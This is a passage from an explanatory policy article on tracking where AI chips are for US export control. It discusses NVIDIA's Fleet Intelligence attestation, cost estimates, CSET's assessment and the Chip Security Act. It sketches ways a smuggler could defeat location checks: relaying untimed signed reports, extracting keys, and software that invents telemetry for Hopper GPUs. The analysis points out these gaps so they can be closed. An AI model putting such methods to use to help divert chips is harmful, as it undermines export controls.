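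SAGE and the fingerprinting program both fail if someone finds a faster way to compute the answer. SAGE checks what code a GPU is running. Unlike the fingerprinting program, it can't tell one GPU from another, because any A100 running the same code would give the same answer. Its verifier also runs in a protected part of the same server's CPU, so network delay doesn't affect the timing. That arrangement suits a customer who trusts the CPU, but not an export regulator.

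### What NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence proves

NVIDIA offers data-centre customers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. It lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", which are companies that rent out GPUs, to use the service. NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

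The service relies on an agent, a program that the customer installs on each server. In a post introducing the service, NVIDIA says the agent collects readings such as power use, temperature and errors, and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud. The agent also requests signed measurements from the GPU once a day or on demand. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service checks the measurements and returns a pass or fail.

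| Information | Where it comes from | Could the owner falsify it without a GPU's key? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and settings | The GPU signs its measurements | No, unless the GPU has an exploitable flaw |
| Power, temperature, activity and errors | Software on the server | Yes, by changing the software |
| The site that a server belongs to | The customer's enrolment of the server | Yes |
| Network delay | Timing of messages to and from the server | Yes, unless the GPU signs the timed reply |

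EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's location-tracking service uses server telemetry and network delay to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. According to NVIDIA's description, the GPU signs measurements, but the description doesn't mention a timed challenge, so there is no public evidence that the GPU signs the reply that NVIDIA times.

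If it doesn't, a smuggler could defeat the location check without extracting a key. A computer in Malaysia could run the agent and answer the timed messages. When the agent needed a signed report, the computer could fetch one from the GPU in Shenzhen, and the extra 25 ms wouldn't matter because that step isn't timed. The location check would then pass for the computer in Malaysia and the identity check for the GPU in Shenzhen.

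NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code, so outside researchers can check whether it sends the GPU a timed request. If it doesn't, NVIDIA could add one, since the GPU can already sign a fresh challenge.

Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the hardware, because NVIDIA's remote service has checked reports from the H100, a Hopper GPU, since 2023. The lack of signed reports from Hopper GPUs leaves a large gap, because an owner could write a program that invents plausible readings for an H100 that is no longer there.

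Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA hasn't said when the new rule starts, which GPU generations it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. The rule applies only to neoclouds, so a shell company that buys GPUs supposedly for its own use might avoid it.

Some buyers may adopt the service anyway. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia says his firm will promise to use it if that helps get exports approved. An honest company has good reason to want a record of where its GPUs are, mainly to document compliance and catch mistakes, and the service is probably adequate for that. The service provides much weaker evidence about a company that wants to deceive NVIDIA.

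### What tracking would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a higher IAPS estimate, based on 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, which comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Since $1 million would pay for only 40 such servers for one year, the two estimates probably describe systems of different sizes.

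Even the highest figure is small compared with the price of the chips. Spread over a million exported GPUs, $12.5 million a year would be $12.50 per GPU. The system could also use existing servers as landmarks. According to Transformer, a demonstration with H100s used Google's cloud servers. But the cost figures leave out investigating suspicious results, which could easily cost more.

CSET assessed location checks more thoroughly in September 2026. It concluded that the United States could deploy them at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that they would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also found significant shortcomings that it thinks policymakers have neglected.

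In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET study, about its methods. CSET judged each way of locating chips by whether its results were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and GPS were not secure enough. If Fleet Intelligence doesn't time a signed reply, it is closer to inventory software than to a secure ping.

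The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This makes sense, because inspecting more GPUs takes more inspectors, while a landmark can challenge more GPUs at almost no extra cost. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up leads. An inspector could also discover a decoy that pings would never detect because it had a good copy of the key.

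CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS considers requiring the ones that work. It also wants a single body to know where every chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times. It recommends that an independent operator certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. NVIDIA would have a conflict if it ran them, because a report of missing GPUs could implicate one of its large customers.

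Voltgrid News, relying on another outlet's account of CSET's work, gives the best achievable accuracy as about 20 miles (32 km). Light travels 32 km through fibre and back in 0.32 ms, so any larger uncertainty in the signing time would make the accuracy worse. At 32 km, the regulator can't tell apart two data centres in the same city.

A location check also doesn't show who is using the GPU. A Chinese company can rent GPUs that never leave Malaysia, and those GPUs will pass every check. BIS issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026. According to Martin, the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

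### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The Chip Security Act is still a bill, but it is close to passing. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the Act is included in the annual defence bill, whose text negotiators released on 8 December 2026. Both chambers of Congress still had to vote on the defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days.

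The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year, instead of the original 180 days, to require a security mechanism on exported chips. It allows both pings and on-site audits, and the audits would suit data centres with no internet connection.

Rehman criticises the committee's version for asking only for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can bring the chips back in time, so audits need to be random or at very short notice. Commerce could require such audits when it writes the rules. It could also decide whether a ping has to carry the GPU's signature, which may matter more to the Act's success than the choice between pings and audits.

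### Arguments for and against tracking

The chip industry's main public objection is that tracking may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America. In July 2025, the association joined other industry groups in calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a technical review before Congress legislated.

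NVIDIA seems to have taken a different view in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that NVIDIA's representatives had said of the proposal, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster supports the bill, but his account fits the technical evidence. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that advanced chips already have remote attestation and that the method has worked on H100s. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence also makes it harder to argue that tracking is impractical.

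A demonstration with a cooperative owner shows that the system can measure distance, but not that it can withstand an owner who extracts keys or tampers with firmware. The industry would make a stronger case by arguing that tracking may be easy to build but hard to secure.

The need for better enforcement is less disputed than it was. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. But *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes him testifying to the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing NVIDIA's chips were being smuggled. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times the number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers.

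Critics also worry about surveillance. An expert interviewed in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) thought many buyers would rightly be uncomfortable with it. According to Transformer, they might turn to Huawei or other Chinese suppliers, although in 2025 those suppliers were far behind in quality and scale. China's suspicions about the H20 suggest that this concern is real.

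How much a tracking system reveals about a GPU's owner depends on its design. From a signed ping, the regulator learns which GPU answered and roughly how far away it was. Fleet Intelligence also reports to NVIDIA how busy, hot and reliable the GPUs are, which a buyer might reasonably want to keep private. An independent operator that collected only signed pings would provide stronger evidence of location and learn less about the owner's business.

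The Act gives less reason to fear a remote shutdown. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring kill switches or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. The group is campaigning for the Act, but it quotes the text directly. A foreign government might still worry that a later law would require either.

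Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* raises the harder objection that location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to treat a passed check as proof of lawful use, but it is a weaker argument against checking at all, because investigators can still learn a great deal when 2,400 GPUs stop responding from Malaysia.

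Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the GPU could connect. A copied key in Malaysia wouldn't be enough to get around this, because the GPU in Shenzhen would need its own valid licence. But a GPU that won't work without a licence is close to what foreign buyers already fear. The smuggler would also have a reason to attack the licence-checking circuit instead of the key.
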